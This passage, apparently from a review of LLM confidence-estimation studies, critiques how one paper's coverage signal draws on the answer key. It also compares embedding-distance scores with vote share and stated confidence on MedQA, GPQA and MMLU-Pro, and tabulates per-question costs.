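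Coverage is flawed because it uses the correct answer to the question it is scoring. Using correct answers to mark a test or to fit weights on past questions is fine. When the candidates come from the same lists, coverage also reveals part of the result. If no list contains the correct answer, 22, the candidate nearest to the trace must be wrong, whatever the trace contains.

The robustness test doesn't remove this problem, because it only replaces the judge with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It does show how closely coverage and marking are linked. On MedQA, coverage alone had an AUROC of 0.843 when Claude judged both the lists and the final answers, but 0.731 when GPT-5 mini marked the final answers instead.

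The median gains of 0.075 and 0.035 both include coverage, so neither shows what a user could achieve. The claim that fusion scores higher than voting at lower cost has the same limitation. In a further test with generated candidates, across 18 combinations of reasoner, dataset and proposer, the median AUROC was 0.78 for the full fusion and 0.69 for geometry and stated confidence without coverage.

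A usable substitute would check whether the proposer's lists contain the reasoner's own answer, which requires no answer key. This would be a form of agreement between models, and experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that a second model can catch errors the first one repeats. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues tested whether Gemini's most frequent answer matched Claude's, and this measure had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.55. But it, too, counted only identical strings as agreement.

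### Distances against votes

Comparisons that use only distances and votes don't have this problem. On GPQA, with four traces for each score, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.710 for Gemini and 0.750 for Claude, compared with 0.690 and 0.747 for vote share. These are practically ties. On MMLU-Pro, also with four traces, a variant of the embedding score led in all six tests by 0.021 to 0.072. (The paper's text says five of six, but its own figures show six.)

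The embedding score's largest lead over vote share is on MedQA. On 273 held-out questions, vote share from ten samples had an AUROC of 0.643 for Gemini and 0.712 for Claude, while the embedding score from four traces, combined with a few measures of agreement, had 0.827 and 0.759. Oddly, the 0.184 lead for Gemini is twice the largest gain reported for the full fusion, even though the fusion also included coverage and was compared with only eight votes. The size of the advantage evidently depends a lot on the questions and on which answer the researchers grade.

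In most of these comparisons, the distance score predicts whether the option nearest the trace is correct, while vote share predicts whether the most common answer is correct. One score can therefore look better only because it rates a different set of answers. To control for this, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues had both scores rate the majority answer. Across the 18 settings with generated candidates, the distance score's AUROC was higher than vote share's by a median of 0.060.

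This control is the best evidence that distances add something to votes, since it doesn't use coverage. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, which are common with only five votes per question. Stated confidence also breaks ties, so a fair test would compare distances with Del and colleagues' combined score, not just with votes.

The smaller lead with E5 also stands, at a median of 0.027 for four traces against eight votes. So does the result of the test that replaced medical vocabulary with codes. With new codes for each question, distances from four traces still beat eight votes on MedQA by 0.065 for Gemini and 0.038 for Claude, though the lead for Claude could easily be due to chance.

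In a pilot with Gemini on MedQA, the paper's embedding method had an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.590 for semantic entropy. However, the embedding method had the text of the four options, one of which was correct, whereas semantic entropy had only the model's free-form answers. Grouping medical phrases by meaning is also error-prone. The result therefore doesn't show that embeddings carry more information than grouped answers in general. A fairer comparison would match every sampled answer to an option first.

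### The conflict over stated confidence

Stated confidence was the best single signal in most of the tests by Del and colleagues, and combining it with agreement brought a large gain. In the study by Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, stated confidence added statistically detectable information in only six of 18 settings. The median AUROC fell from 0.80 with coverage and geometry to 0.78 when stated confidence was added.

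Stated confidence doesn't look harmful in the individual settings, even though the median dropped when it was added. Adding it raised the AUROC in eight settings, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in three, and the average change was close to zero. Each setting had only about 200 questions, so many real but modest gains would go undetected. Fitting one more weak signal can also lower the AUROC on held-out questions.

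Much of the conflict probably arises because the studies added stated confidence to different signals. Del and colleagues added it to agreement, while Boubnovski Martell and colleagues added it to a score that already contained information from the answer key. Without coverage, adding stated confidence to geometry raised the AUROC in nine settings and lowered it in five, and the median rose from 0.66 to 0.69. That gain is still much smaller than the one Del and colleagues found.

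The prediction target may also put self-reports at a disadvantage. According to the paper, its AUROCs measure how well each signal predicts whether the candidate nearest the trace is correct. Suppose the proposer lists 24, 23 and 12, while the model correctly concludes 22 and states 95% confidence. The nearest candidate is wrong, so the test treats the self-report as overconfident and the zero coverage as a correct warning. On GPQA, average coverage was about 0.71, so this could happen fairly often.

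The two studies also used different models. Del and colleagues used three reasoning models with long traces in context. In the other study, Gemini and Claude wrote short visible explanations, and Llama 3.3 70B had no reasoning training. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.62 for Llama and between 0.62 and 0.78 for Claude. Adding Claude's stated confidence to geometry and coverage never lowered the AUROC. Differences between models therefore explain some of the conflict, which fits the earlier evidence that reasoning models report their confidence better.

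Two differences in the prompts could help explain the conflict. Del and colleagues asked for confidence in the same reply as the answer and described five points on the scale (25, for example, meant significant doubts). Boubnovski Martell and colleagues asked in a second turn and allowed only an integer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports a low correlation between formats, which shows that such changes can reorder the scores. But when Del and colleagues tried three wordings of their same-reply prompt, the AUROC in each field varied by less than 0.04, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the conflict.

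Whether the model can see the answer options may matter more. A model that sees them can lower its confidence when its result isn't among them, as Yoon and colleagues observed. Most tasks in the first study were multiple choice with visible options, whereas the second study hid the options. In the first study, a single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.787 on the multiple-choice mathematics questions, but 0.687 on GSM8K and 0.664 on AIME, which have no options. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

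An experiment to decide between these explanations would give both groups of models the same questions, with the options shown in one condition and hidden in the other. Each model would write four traces per question and state its confidence under both prompts. The researchers would fix each model's majority answer as the target, grade it, and measure how much stated confidence adds to agreement, to distances and to both, leaving out coverage. If the gain is large for every model, then coverage and the choice of target caused most of the conflict. If the gain appears only for the reasoning models, the models are the cause, and if it appears only with visible options, the options are the cause. Each condition would need at least a thousand questions, so MedQA would suit the experiment better than GPQA.

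### Prices per question

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues calculated costs at May 2026 prices. Their quality comparison uses eight votes as the baseline, but their cost comparison uses ten. The last column below shows how many ordinary samples the price of the fusion would buy.

| Questions and model | Ten samples | Fusion with four traces | Equivalent number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Gemini | 2.02 cents | 1.11 cents | 5.5 |
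| MedQA, Claude | 6.07 cents | 2.94 cents | 4.8 |
| GPQA, Gemini | 3.30 cents | 1.62 cents | 4.9 |
| GPQA, Claude | 9.14 cents | 4.16 cents | 4.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini | 1.73 cents | 0.99 cents | 5.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, Claude | 6.13 cents | 2.96 cents | 4.8 |

The paper gives totals of $0.2839 and $0.1379 "per question", but these are sums over the six settings. The averages are 4.7 and 2.3 cents, a saving of 51%. Against the eight samples used in the quality comparison, the saving is 39%. An equal-cost comparison would use five or six votes, which would make voting look somewhat worse. These figures don't help a user who can't compute coverage, but they do show that the proposer, judge and confidence calls together cost about as much as one or two extra traces.

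When the options are known, a score based on distances alone from four traces costs practically the same as four votes, because embedding the traces costs only about 0.003 cents per question. A user without a list of options must also pay for a model to propose candidates. The method of Pandey and colleagues, which adds hedge counts to stated confidence, needs only one trace, but the user must be able to read that trace or a summary of it.

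Voting also doesn't need ten samples for every question. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* notes that a fixed budget wastes samples on easy problems, and under the stopping rule described earlier, four samples are enough if they all agree. The questions that stop at four all have the same agreement score, but the user can rank them by stated confidence if each sample includes one, which takes only a few more tokens.
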